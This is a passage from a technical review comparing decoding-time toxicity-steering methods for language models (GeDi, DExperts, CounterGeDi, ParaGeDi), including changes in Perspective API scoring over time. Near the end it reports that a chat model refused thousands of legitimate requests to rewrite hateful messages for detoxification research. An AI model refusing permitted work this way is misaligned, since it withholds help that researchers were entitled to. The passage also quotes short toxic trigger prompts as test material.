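| GPT-2 with PPLM | 30% | 4.19 |
| **Greedy** | | |
| GPT-2 | 60% | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 27% | 4.47 |
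| GPT-2 with PPLM | 28% | 4.41 |
| Guide writing directly | 37% | 4.19 |
| GPT-3 | 57% | 4.32 |
| GPT-3 with GeDi | 21% | 4.23 |

GeDi cut toxicity by more than half in all three comparisons with an unsteered model (p < 0.001 for each). It was significantly less toxic than PPLM with top-p sampling (p = 0.02), but the two were about equally toxic under greedy decoding (p = 0.87), where GeDi's advantage was speed. Steered GPT-3 had a lower toxicity rate than steered GPT-2 (21% against 27%), but with 100 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

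One of the prompts is "Then she stuck a 3 foot metal rod up". Without steering, GPT-2 and GPT-3 both continue it with a sexual scene. With GeDi, GPT-2 writes that the woman put the rod up in a tree and then fell, while GPT-3 describes a search with a metal detector. In each case, steering changed the next few words, and the base model then wrote a different story.

An example in Krause and colleagues' blog post shows the same kind of change after a more aggressive opening, "You should just kill". GPT-2's first word is "yourself". With GeDi, the text continues with "this one" and soon turns to assigning players to sports teams with a spreadsheet. The result is harmless, though the change of subject may be hard to follow.

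These results also help explain the failure on toxic prompts. Greedy GPT-2, which always picks the most likely next word, produced toxic text for 60% of the trigger prompts, and GeDi reduced this to 27%. GeDi can therefore work even when the base model often favours toxic words, so the abusive wording of a toxic prompt must also matter, either by weakening the guide's evidence or by raising the scores. The comparison isn't exact, since people judged one test and the Perspective API judged the other.

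GeDi barely changed fluency. The only significant difference from an unsteered model was an improvement, from 4.32 to 4.47 for greedy GPT-2 (p = 0.005). In the blog post's test, which also used 100 trigger prompts, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale, while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a four-point scale. The annotators were told to judge quality separately from toxicity, but some may still have rated offensive text lower.

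The choice of prompts probably favoured GeDi. The classifier used to select them was trained on the same Jigsaw comments as the guide, so it picked prompts that lead to the kinds of toxicity the guide can recognise. Prompts that lead to politely worded prejudice were less likely to be selected. The selection also relied on GPT-2's continuations, but GPT-3 produced toxic text from these prompts too, at a rate of 57%.

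### Identical figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In the automatic test, greedy GPT-2 and greedy GPT-3 have the same values for all four figures in the table above and the same standard deviations, 0.18 for toxic prompts and 0.16 for non-toxic ones.

The two models could well have been similarly toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that a small GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced toxic output on 88% and 87% of toxic prompts, and on 48% and 50% of non-toxic ones. But an exact match on six figures would still be surprising. A share of 79% measured on 1,054 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so two equally toxic models could easily differ by a point on that figure alone. Someone may have copied one row into the other by mistake, but the match could also be a coincidence.

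The figures for GPT-2 look plausible. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic, close to the 5% in the table. We can't tell from this whether the GPT-3 row is correct, because GPT-3's true rate could be similar.

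The table is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 was exactly as toxic as GPT-2, or that a model's size makes no difference. It also leaves uncertain how much GeDi reduced GPT-3's toxicity in the automatic test. Krause and colleagues report that this reduction was strongly significant in a paired test. Such a test requires a separate score for each GPT-3 continuation, so those scores presumably existed. The human test is better evidence. Its toxicity figures for the two unsteered models differ, at 60% and 57%, and it shows a large reduction for GPT-3 without relying on the doubtful row.

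## The DExperts comparison, and how far toxicity scores can be compared

GeDi's developers ran most of the toxicity tests described so far. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known outside test in *DExperts*, which presents their rival method of the same name, short for "decoding-time experts". They tested both methods on 10,000 harmless prompts. GeDi cut the share of prompts that led to toxic text by more than half, and DExperts cut it by three-quarters.

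### Adding a difference of log-probabilities

DExperts uses two guides. The expert is a copy of GPT-2 trained further on text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert is a copy trained on text with the unwanted one. Both read the text so far and give every candidate token v a probability, P⁺ and P⁻. The base model's score then changes by the difference between their logarithms:

log steered probability = log P(v | text) + α × [log P⁺(v | text) − log P⁻(v | text)] + a constant

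This is the same as multiplying the base model's probability by the ratio P⁺/P⁻ raised to the power α. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues set α to 2, so if a word is ten times as likely in clean comments as in toxic ones, its probability relative to that of a neutral word increases 100-fold.

The difference in brackets corresponds to GeDi's log-likelihood ratio, Δ(v). GeDi adds ω × log σ((S + Δ(v))/t) to the base model's score, while DExperts adds α × Δ(v). DExperts has no running total S, no division by the length t, and no σ function that turns the evidence into a probability.

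DExperts keeps no running total, so it steers equally strongly whether the text so far is friendly or abusive. GeDi steers slightly less when the earlier text already fits the desired class.

DExperts doesn't divide by length, so its steering doesn't fade. The word in the example gains a factor of 100 at every position. With GeDi at ω = 30, after neutral text, it gains a factor of 62 million at the first position, 93 at the seventh and 2.3 at the fortieth. GeDi therefore steers more strongly than DExperts for about six tokens and more weakly after that.

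DExperts doesn't use σ, so its boost has no ceiling. GeDi's class probability can't exceed 1, so extra evidence hardly matters once a word is clearly in the wanted class. At the first position, GeDi boosts a word that is 1,000 times as likely in clean text as in toxic text only 17 times as much as a word that is ten times as likely. DExperts boosts it 10,000 times as much. GeDi's ceiling seems the better design for avoiding insults, since a word that is already harmless needs no further boost. If the formula gives DExperts an advantage, it more likely comes from steering that stays strong throughout the text than from the missing ceiling.

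Liu and colleagues trained the toxicity guides on online comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic. The expert mainly provides a contrast. Both guides learn the style of online comments, and this shared style cancels in the subtraction, much as "cinematic" cancels between GeDi's two codes.

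### Ten thousand harmless prompts

The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the prompts were a random sample of the non-toxic ones in RealToxicityPrompts. Each system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The Perspective API scored their toxicity, and a larger GPT-2 measured their perplexity. PPLM ran on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was slow. The table also includes DAPT, which trains the base model further on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages.

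| System | Average score of most toxic sample | Chance of at least one toxic sample | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Clean expert writing directly | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
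| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts beat GeDi on both toxicity and perplexity. Guide size made little difference to toxicity, since guides with 124 million parameters did slightly better than guides with 774 million. So GeDi's guide, with 345 million, was probably large enough.

In the anti-expert-only version, the base model takes the expert's place. The subtraction is then between general web text and toxic comments, so the style of online comments no longer cancels out. Toxicity stayed below GeDi's level, but perplexity rose to 52. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the loss of fluency to a weaker contrast.

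GeDi did worse in the DExperts comparison than in its developers' own test, even after allowing for the number of samples. If every sample had the same chance of being toxic, unsteered GPT-2's rate of 0.520 in 25 samples would correspond to about 0.25 in ten, which is what Krause and colleagues measured. GeDi's 0.217 would correspond to about 0.09, but they measured 0.04. Allowing for some prompts being riskier than others would make this gap slightly larger. The two tests used different sizes of GPT-2 and probably different versions of the guide, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

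Liu and colleagues also had three crowd workers compare pairs of continuations for 120 of the prompts, one from DExperts and one from another system. The workers judged which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more relevant, or rated them equal. They picked DExperts as less toxic more often than GeDi, PPLM, DAPT or unsteered GPT-2, though its lead over unsteered GPT-2 was only ten percentage points. They found it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2. A small lead in toxicity is expected with harmless prompts, because most pairs contain nothing toxic for steering to remove.

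This human test matters because the Perspective API isn't fully independent of either method. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) says Jigsaw trained the API on its own comment data. GeDi and DExperts both learned from comments that Jigsaw released, so their guides may share some of the API's blind spots. Hartmann and colleagues make a stronger claim that the evaluation is circular, and list DExperts among the methods whose training labels came from the API itself. That appears to be a mistake, since Liu and colleagues used human labels for DExperts. The circularity charge does apply to DAPT in this test, because Liu and colleagues used the API to select its training documents.

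DExperts also worked on Ada, a small version of GPT-3, where it could reweight only the 100 most likely tokens. The chance of at least one toxic sample fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Liu and colleagues didn't run GeDi on Ada. On GPT-2 Large, generating a 20-token continuation took 0.094 seconds without steering, 0.276 with GeDi, and between 0.186 and 0.334 with DExperts, depending on the size of its guide models.

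### Steering against the tone of the prompt

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether each method could reverse the tone of a prompt. They took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and used a classifier to rate the continuations as positive or negative. They drew 2,500 negative prompts from openings with 25 negative continuations, 2,500 positive prompts from openings with 24 or 25 positive continuations, and 5,000 neutral prompts from openings with 12 or 13 positive continuations.

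DExperts used guides trained on fewer than 10,000 film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and α was 3.2. GeDi used the guide its developers had trained on IMDb. The percentages in the table are the share of continuations with the target sentiment.

| Target and system | Neutral prompts | Prompts with the opposite tone | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | | | |
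| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| DExperts, large guides | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |
| Positive expert writing directly | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
| **Negative** | | | |
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.9% | 29.28 |
| GeDi | 91.3% | 60.4% | 84.11 |
| DExperts, large guides | 96.2% | 64.0% | 45.91 |
| Negative expert writing directly | 75.7% | 38.3% | 65.11 |

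With either method, most continuations of negative prompts stayed negative. Turning positive prompts negative was much easier. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected bad event can easily change the tone of a positive opening, whereas a negative opening is harder to reverse. The positive expert turned negative prompts positive most often when it generated the text by itself, but only by steering nearly everything towards films.

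DExperts did better here even though only GeDi keeps a running total, which should have helped it slightly. Crowd workers agreed with the classifier about negative prompts. On positive prompts, they found GeDi almost as good as DExperts at producing negative text, but they found its text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

The anti-expert alone had reduced toxicity well, but when it was used to steer negative prompts towards positive sentiment, only 4.4% of the continuations were positive. An anti-expert may be enough for reducing toxicity because avoiding toxic words leaves plenty of ordinary ways to continue. Text that avoids negative words can still be neutral, so making it positive also requires steering towards positive language.

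### How fair the test was to GeDi

The results are good evidence that DExperts, as its developers built it, controlled GPT-2 Large better than GeDi did at its recommended settings. Liu and colleagues also conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than first turning them into class probabilities. The experiments don't isolate the effect of that change, because the two systems differed in other ways too.

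DExperts and GeDi discard unlikely tokens at different stages. DExperts first reduces the base model's list to the most likely tokens that make up 90% of the probability, then applies the guides. GeDi reweights the whole vocabulary first, so its guide can move very unlikely tokens into the final list, as in attribute collapse. A few such tokens can raise perplexity a lot.

Cutting the list first may therefore explain much of the gap between perplexities of 32 and 60. Liu and colleagues could easily have tested this by running GeDi with the same early cut, or DExperts without it, but they report neither test. The early cut also prevents DExperts from ever choosing a harmless word outside the base model's list.

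The settings may also have put GeDi at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues used a steering weight of 30, a filter that keeps at least 20% of the probability, and a repetition penalty of 1.2. These settings came from the 2020 preprint, where Krause and colleagues used them with greedy decoding, but this test used random sampling. The penalty also applies to common words such as "the", so it probably raised perplexity. It could also explain why GeDi's text had the most varied vocabulary in the toxicity test, even more varied than unsteered GPT-2's. Liu and colleagues list no such penalty for DExperts.

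The DExperts paper chose its own method's weight, α, after examining the tradeoff between toxicity and fluency, but kept GeDi's weight fixed. A fairer test would have tried several weights for both methods. Changing GeDi's weight alone probably wouldn't have reversed the result, though, because doing so usually improves either toxicity or perplexity while worsening the other, and GeDi was behind on both.

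Differences in training data are a less convincing explanation. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi's guide on the same reviews as their own guides, and GeDi's control got worse by one or two percentage points. For toxicity, they trained DExperts on as few as 650 toxic comments, and its average worst-case score was about the same as GeDi's. A shortage of data probably didn't hold GeDi back, although label quality may have.

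A later replication supports DExperts but can't settle the comparison, because it didn't include GeDi. When Surana and colleagues added DExperts to the smallest GPT-2, with α = 1.5 and one continuation per prompt, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. This result is consistent with the 0.128 in the original test, which corresponds to about 0.5% per sample if all samples are equally likely to be toxic.

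On ToxiGen, which contains prejudiced statements without slurs, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues didn't run unsteered GPT-2 on those prompts, so the result doesn't show how much toxicity steering removed, though they read it as a weakness against implicit hate speech. They report that DExperts took 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen instead of 2.0. The length limit would account for nearly all the extra time, because DExperts does the same computation for every token and the ToxiGen continuations could run to 30 tokens instead of 20. Surana and colleagues suggest instead that difficult prompts require more processing.

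### The same text, scored again

Liu and colleagues compared every system using scores from the same period. Later papers often copy such scores and add a new system's scores beside them, but the comparison is valid only if the scoring tool stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that the Perspective API had changed substantially.

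In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way.

Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with compound swear words rose from below 0.25 in 2020 to above 0.6. The newer API was probably more accurate on examples like these, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

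The changes could also come quickly. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had an average worst-case score of 0.332 when its developers published it and 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. They found no announcement that would explain the drop. They also rescored text from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd without any change to its text.

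The clearest figures for GeDi are in *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), a second paper by the same group. The group rescored the text that GeDi, PPLM and DAPT had produced for the 2021 comparison, but ran DExperts again, so its text is new.

| System | Worst-case score, 2021 | Worst-case score, 2023 | Chance of a toxic sample, 2021 | Chance of a toxic sample, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
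| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.39 | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.21 | 0.128 | 0.02 |

The five systems rank in the same order by the 2021 and 2023 scores, so DExperts' lead over GeDi doesn't depend on which of the two API versions is used. But the size of the improvement changes. GeDi cut the chance of a toxic sample by 58% according to the 2021 scores and by 76% according to the 2023 scores. A small change in scores can greatly affect this measure, because a continuation that drops from 0.55 to 0.45 no longer counts as toxic.

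Even the set of "non-toxic" prompts depends on when the prompts were scored. Liu and colleagues selected theirs using the 2020 scores. If researchers rescore the prompts as well as the continuations, thousands of prompts once scored as toxic move into the non-toxic group. Pozzobon and colleagues tested five unsteered models and found that this raised the measured toxicity again, especially for toxic prompts, because only the most toxic prompts were still classed as toxic.

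### Old and new scores in one table

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, compares a new steering method with earlier ones on GPT-2 Large. Its figures for GeDi, DExperts, DAPT and PPLM are identical to those from 2021. But its figures for unsteered GPT-2, 0.385 and 0.254, are close to the 2023 values and far from the 0.527 and 0.520 that Liu and colleagues measured. The comparison therefore almost certainly mixes the two scales, with the GPT-2 row coming from a newer version of the API than the rows beneath it.

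| Scores | GPT-2, worst case | GeDi, worst case | Apparent reduction | GPT-2, chance of a toxic sample | GeDi, chance of a toxic sample | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 2021 | 0.527 | 0.363 | 31% | 0.520 | 0.217 | 58% |
| Both from 2023 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 38% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 76% |
| Mixed | 0.385 | 0.363 | 6% | 0.254 | 0.217 | 15% |

In the mixed comparison, GeDi seems to barely reduce toxicity. DAPT (0.428) and PPLM (0.520) even appear to make GPT-2 more toxic, although both scored below it when Liu and colleagues measured them together. Readers who don't know when each row was scored can take this seemingly impossible result as a warning that the scores may not be comparable.

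The mixture also makes the new method look better by comparison. Its probability of producing a toxic sample is 0.015, which is about a fourteenth of GeDi's 2021 figure but a quarter of GeDi's 2023 figure, and close to DExperts' 2023 figure of 0.02. The new method may still be the best of the three, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

In a shorter table, Yidou-Weng and colleagues mistakenly list GeDi's 0.217 under average toxicity. The figure is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25, and the average toxicity of a single continuation can't be calculated from it.

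Other papers handle old scores more carefully. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) puts results from earlier work in a separate figure and notes that they come from an older version of the API. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* dates its use of the API to June 2022 and warns that the API's output may change. A date lets readers see that old and new scores may not be comparable, though it doesn't correct for the difference.

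### Comparisons after the API closes

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the text their systems generate and to rescore older text whenever they compare it with new text. Rescoring with the Perspective API will be possible only until the end of December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February, so in practice only existing users can still rescore text with it.

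Hartmann and colleagues have saved the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Future classifiers can be compared against this fixed archive, but it can't provide scores for new text generated with later steering methods. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers that don't change without notice.

Researchers can still compare GeDi with newer methods by using a new classifier to score the text from the 2021 test together with text from a current system. The 2021 text is still available, as the 2023 rescoring showed. The results won't match any published Perspective figure, but both systems will be measured on the same scale.

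## Politeness and rewriting: CounterGeDi and ParaGeDi

In the toxicity tests, GeDi often kept text clean by changing the subject, as in the continuation where the woman with the metal rod put it up in a tree. That doesn't work when the text has to reply to a particular message or reword it without changing its meaning. Two later systems adapted GeDi to these tasks. CounterGeDi writes polite replies to hate speech, and ParaGeDi rewrites toxic sentences in clean language.

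### How CounterGeDi writes a reply

Counterspeech is a direct reply that challenges a hateful message. Staff at some non-profit organisations write it, which can be mentally taxing. Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *COUNTERGEDI*, set out to give these writers suggested replies to edit, in a tone the writers could choose.

CounterGeDi starts with DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model based on GPT-2 and trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. It trains DialoGPT further on three collections of hateful messages paired with replies. In CONAN, experts from non-profit organisations answered 408 messages, most of them Islamophobic. The other two collections contain messages from Reddit and the social network Gab, with replies by crowd workers.

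Six guides controlled tone, one each for politeness, non-toxicity, joy, anger, sadness and fear. The politeness data were 1.39 million posts sorted into nine classes, and Saha and colleagues counted only the top class, about a fifth of the posts, as polite. The anti-control code therefore covered everything from rudeness to ordinary courtesy, and the guide learned to distinguish very polite text from all the rest.

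DialoGPT takes the hateful message as input and generates the first ten tokens of the reply without steering. The guide then steers the rest, using only the reply as input, so abuse in the original message can't distort its probabilities as toxic prompts may have done in the original GeDi tests. But the guide also can't take into account what the reply is answering, and it starts too late to prevent a rude opening.

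With a single guide, Saha and colleagues set ω to 1, which is a very small weight if the method divides by length. At the eleventh token, a word ten times as likely in very polite text would then gain only about 10% over a neutral word, unless the guide's learned scale was large. They kept GeDi's other settings, so the filter probably accounted for much of the steering.

### More polite, slightly less toxic

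Separate classifiers scored the replies for politeness (0 to 7) and non-toxicity (0 to 1). BLEU-2 (0 to 100) measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with the human replies. The grammar score comes from a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English sentences.

| Measure and guide | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politeness** | | | |
| No guide | 3.91 | 5.24 | 5.14 |
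| Politeness guide | 4.54 | 6.05 | 6.11 |
| **Non-toxicity** | | | |
| No guide | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Non-toxicity guide | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| **BLEU-2** | | | |
| No guide | 12.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Politeness guide | 12.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Non-toxicity guide | 13.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| **Grammar** | | | |
| No guide | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Politeness guide | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Non-toxicity guide | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

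Politeness rose by 15% to 19%. The politeness guide lowered the grammar score on CONAN and raised it slightly on Reddit and Gab, while the non-toxicity guide lowered the score only on Reddit. Steering towards joy, anger or fear lowered the score on all three datasets. Saha and colleagues describe a slight overall loss of fluency, which matches the emotion results but not the politeness or non-toxicity results.

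CounterGeDi takes the steady BLEU-2 scores as a sign that the replies stayed relevant. BLEU-2 is a weak test of relevance because replies to hate speech share many stock phrases. One of the paper's samples answers an antisemitic message by objecting to a word used about Muslims. CONAN also has about nine replies per message, and the random split appears to have been by message-reply pair, in which case most test messages also appeared in training.

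With the politeness guide, one sample reply begins by objecting to the insult of a whole religion and ends with "thank you! happy new year!" Some of the strangeness in the samples probably comes from the decoding settings, since Saha and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 3.5 instead of the usual 1.2.

### What readers noticed

Five students rated how strongly each reply showed the intended attribute, from 0 to 5, without knowing which system had written it. They rated 20 sets of three replies for each dataset and attribute, with two students rating each reply. The table compares their ratings for politeness and joy with the classifier's score for joy.

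| Dataset | Politeness, human rating | Joy, human rating | Joy, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 0.59 → 2.00 | 2.50 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.34 |
| Reddit | 2.66 → 3.50 | 2.50 → 3.33 | 0.63 → 0.72 |
| Gab | 2.17 → 3.21 | 2.50 → 2.92 | 0.66 → 0.77 |

The politeness ratings rose on all three datasets, which supports the classifier's results, but each average covers only 20 replies, so the size of any one gain is uncertain. For joy on CONAN, the classifier recorded an 88% increase, its largest gain for joy, while the readers' ratings dropped sharply. A joyful sample reply to a different message may help explain the disagreement. It includes "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather", which uses many cheerful words but doesn't answer hate speech.

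The readers rated only how much of the attribute each reply showed. They didn't judge whether a reply made sense or might persuade anyone, so we can't tell from the study whether polite steering makes better counterspeech. Saha and colleagues advise against sending such replies without human editing.

### Why non-toxicity rose less

The toxicity guide was a much weaker classifier than the politeness guide, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.60 compared with 0.93. A guide that often misclassifies toxic and clean text will also be wrong about which words to penalise, so we would expect a smaller gain.

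F1 probably exaggerates the difference, though. Only 4% of posts in the toxicity test set were toxic, while 20% of those in the politeness test set were polite, and F1 tends to be lower when one class is rare. AUC, which doesn't depend on how common each class is, was 0.84 for toxicity and 0.93 for politeness.

There was also less toxicity to remove. On Reddit, unguided replies already scored 0.82 for non-toxicity, and the guide closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score. The politeness guide closed 46% of its gap there, so non-toxicity still improved less, but the difference is smaller than in the raw percentages.

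Good classification isn't enough either. The fear guide had an F1 of 0.94, yet the fear score never rose above 0.06. Steering can only select among words the base model is likely enough to produce, and a model trained to respond to hate speech rarely writes fearful replies.

### Several guides at once

To combine guides, Saha and colleagues multiply the base model's probability by one class probability per guide, each with its own weight:

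steered probability of v ∝ P(v | text) × G₁(c₁ | text, v)^ω₁ × G₂(c₂ | text, v)^ω₂ × …

With exact class probabilities and weights of 1, multiplying the probabilities would be correct only if the attributes were independent given the text. Politeness and non-toxicity aren't, because very polite text is rarely toxic, so the product counts some of the same evidence twice. The weights in these experiments always added up to 1, which limits the effect. With two guides, each had a weight of 0.5. With three, politeness and non-toxicity had 0.3 each and the emotion had 0.4.

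Each cell in the table gives the scores for CONAN, Reddit and Gab in that order.

| Guides | Politeness | Joy | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 / 5.24 / 5.14 | 0.18 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Only the guide for that attribute | 4.54 / 6.05 / 6.11 | 0.34 / 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Joy, politeness, non-toxicity | 4.13 / 5.79 / 5.68 | 0.49 / 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.87 |
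| Anger, politeness, non-toxicity | 3.06 / 4.24 / 4.11 | – | 0.67 / 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Politeness, non-toxicity | – | 0.37 / 0.76 / 0.82 | – |
| Joy, non-toxicity | 3.44 / 5.12 / 5.09 | – | – |
| Anger, non-toxicity | 2.79 / 3.46 / 3.41 | – | – |

Combining the joy, politeness and non-toxicity guides raised the joy score well above its level with the joy guide alone, even though the joy guide's weight fell from 1 to 0.4. This is probably because the joy classifier responds to polite phrases such as "thank you". Even without the joy guide, the politeness and non-toxicity guides produced higher joy scores than the joy guide did alone.

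Politeness, by contrast, stayed below its single-guide level, possibly because the guides shared the weight. A word with a class probability of 0.8 under the politeness guide that is neutral under the others gains a factor of 1.6 over a neutral word at a weight of 1, but only 1.15 at a weight of 0.3. Weaker guidance should leave politeness between the unguided and single-guide levels, which is where it fell on all three datasets.

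With anger among the attributes, politeness fell below the level of replies with no guide, even though a politeness guide was running. A smaller weight can't explain that, so the attributes must have worked against each other. If an angry word has class probabilities of 0.9 for anger, 0.2 for politeness and 0.3 for non-toxicity, these weights make it 18% less likely relative to a neutral word, despite the anger guide. A milder word of reproach might become more likely and still make the reply less polite. The anger score was also about 30% lower than with the anger guide alone.

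Adding the politeness guide to the other two still helped, by 0.6 to 0.7 points alongside joy and 0.3 to 0.8 alongside anger. The comparison doesn't isolate the politeness guide's effect, because removing one guide also raised the weights of the remaining two. The results for sadness and fear on Reddit are less reliable because their politeness scores, 3.56 and 4.00, are identical to those for CONAN, which looks like a copying error.

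### ParaGeDi: a paraphraser as the base model

A reply can use any words that suit the occasion. A rewritten message has to keep what its author meant, and nothing in GeDi's formula requires that. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, therefore replaced the base model with a paraphraser, a model trained to restate a sentence in other words. Their system, ParaGeDi, chooses each token v of the rewrite by

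steered probability of v ∝ P(v | rewrite so far, source) × G(clean | rewrite so far, v)^ω

The first factor keeps the rewrite close to the source, and the second steers it away from toxic words. Strictly, the class probability should also depend on the source. Dale and colleagues leave the source out, so an ordinary GeDi guide works without being trained on pairs of sentences. This approximation ignores some useful information. For example, if the source ends in an insult, the paraphraser is likely to end with one too, but the guide can't use the source to predict that.

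ParaGeDi needs only a general paraphraser and separate collections of toxic and clean text. It doesn't need toxic sentences paired with clean versions. This was an advantage in 2021, when such pairs were scarce.

Steering a paraphraser too hard changes the meaning. In the made-up example below, the source is "Your plan is stupid" and the rewrite so far is "Your plan is". The table omits the paraphraser's other candidates, and the last three columns are rescaled to add up to 100%.

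| Next word | Paraphraser | Class probability (clean) | ω = 3 | ω = 10 | ω = 10, class probability capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.60 | 0.1 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| dumb | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| unwise | 0.10 | 0.6 | 93% | 63% | 99% |
| fun | 0.001 | 0.9 | 3% | 37% | 1% |

At ω = 3, the rewrite is most likely to use "unwise", which keeps the criticism and drops the insult. At ω = 10, "fun" becomes a serious candidate because it is even less toxic, although it reverses the meaning. Dale and colleagues guard against this by capping the guide's correction, so the paraphraser's probabilities determine the ranking among words that reach the cap. They also generate several rewrites and use a toxicity classifier to choose one.

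### How well ParaGeDi works

A rewrite can fail by staying toxic, losing the meaning or reading badly, and avoiding all three failures is much harder than avoiding any one. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured all three when they applied ParaGeDi to hate speech from social media. They compared ParaGeDi with BART, a text-to-text model from 2019, which they trained on pairs of hateful and rewritten messages. CondBERT, the second method from the ParaGeDi paper, replaces toxic words one at a time.

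| Method | Non-toxic | Similarity to source | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on pairs | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Source left unchanged | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

ParaGeDi removed as much toxicity as BART and was the best of the methods not trained on the pairs. BART kept slightly more of the meaning and wrote more fluently, so training on pairs is the better choice where pairs exist. The last row shows that the toxicity classifier labeled 31% of the original hate speech non-toxic, so some of the 95% that it labeled non-toxic after rewriting may still be hateful.

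*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* includes a ParaGeDi rewrite that reads "I would not eat food touched by a monk." The sentence still expresses contempt for a group of people, but it contains no offensive word, so a guide that scores words for toxicity would penalize little in it.

Rewording the whole sentence also risks changing parts that were harmless. Gusev (2022), in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, instead trained one model to mark which words to keep, delete or replace, and a second to fill the gaps. The second model wasn't needed for 27% of the test sentences. Human judges in a shared task scored the system highest of the competing entries for removing toxicity (82.4%), but its rewrites were less close to the source than those of a simpler baseline.

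Gusev also tried generating several rewrites and picking the one with the best automatic scores. The scores improved, but human ratings did not, because the generator had produced wordings that scored higher than they deserved. This is a reason to be cautious about any system that selects its output with the same kind of tool later used to grade it.

### Rewriting in 2025 and 2026

The simplest approach now is to ask a chat model for a clean version of a toxic sentence. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Given a few examples in the prompt, the model beat the best trained systems on ParaDetox, a standard English collection of toxic sentences and human rewrites. Small models can remove toxicity too. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 processed 20,000 statements from ToxiGen, and only about 0.01%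 of the results counted as toxic.

Chat models may refuse to rewrite a message, a problem GeDi and ParaGeDi don't have. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write their training pairs, and it refused 4,103 of 11,905 hateful messages. A more detailed prompt produced rewrites for 474 of these, but 30% of the messages still had none. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some had no meaning worth keeping once the hate was removed. A moderation tool would need another way to handle the messages left without a rewrite.

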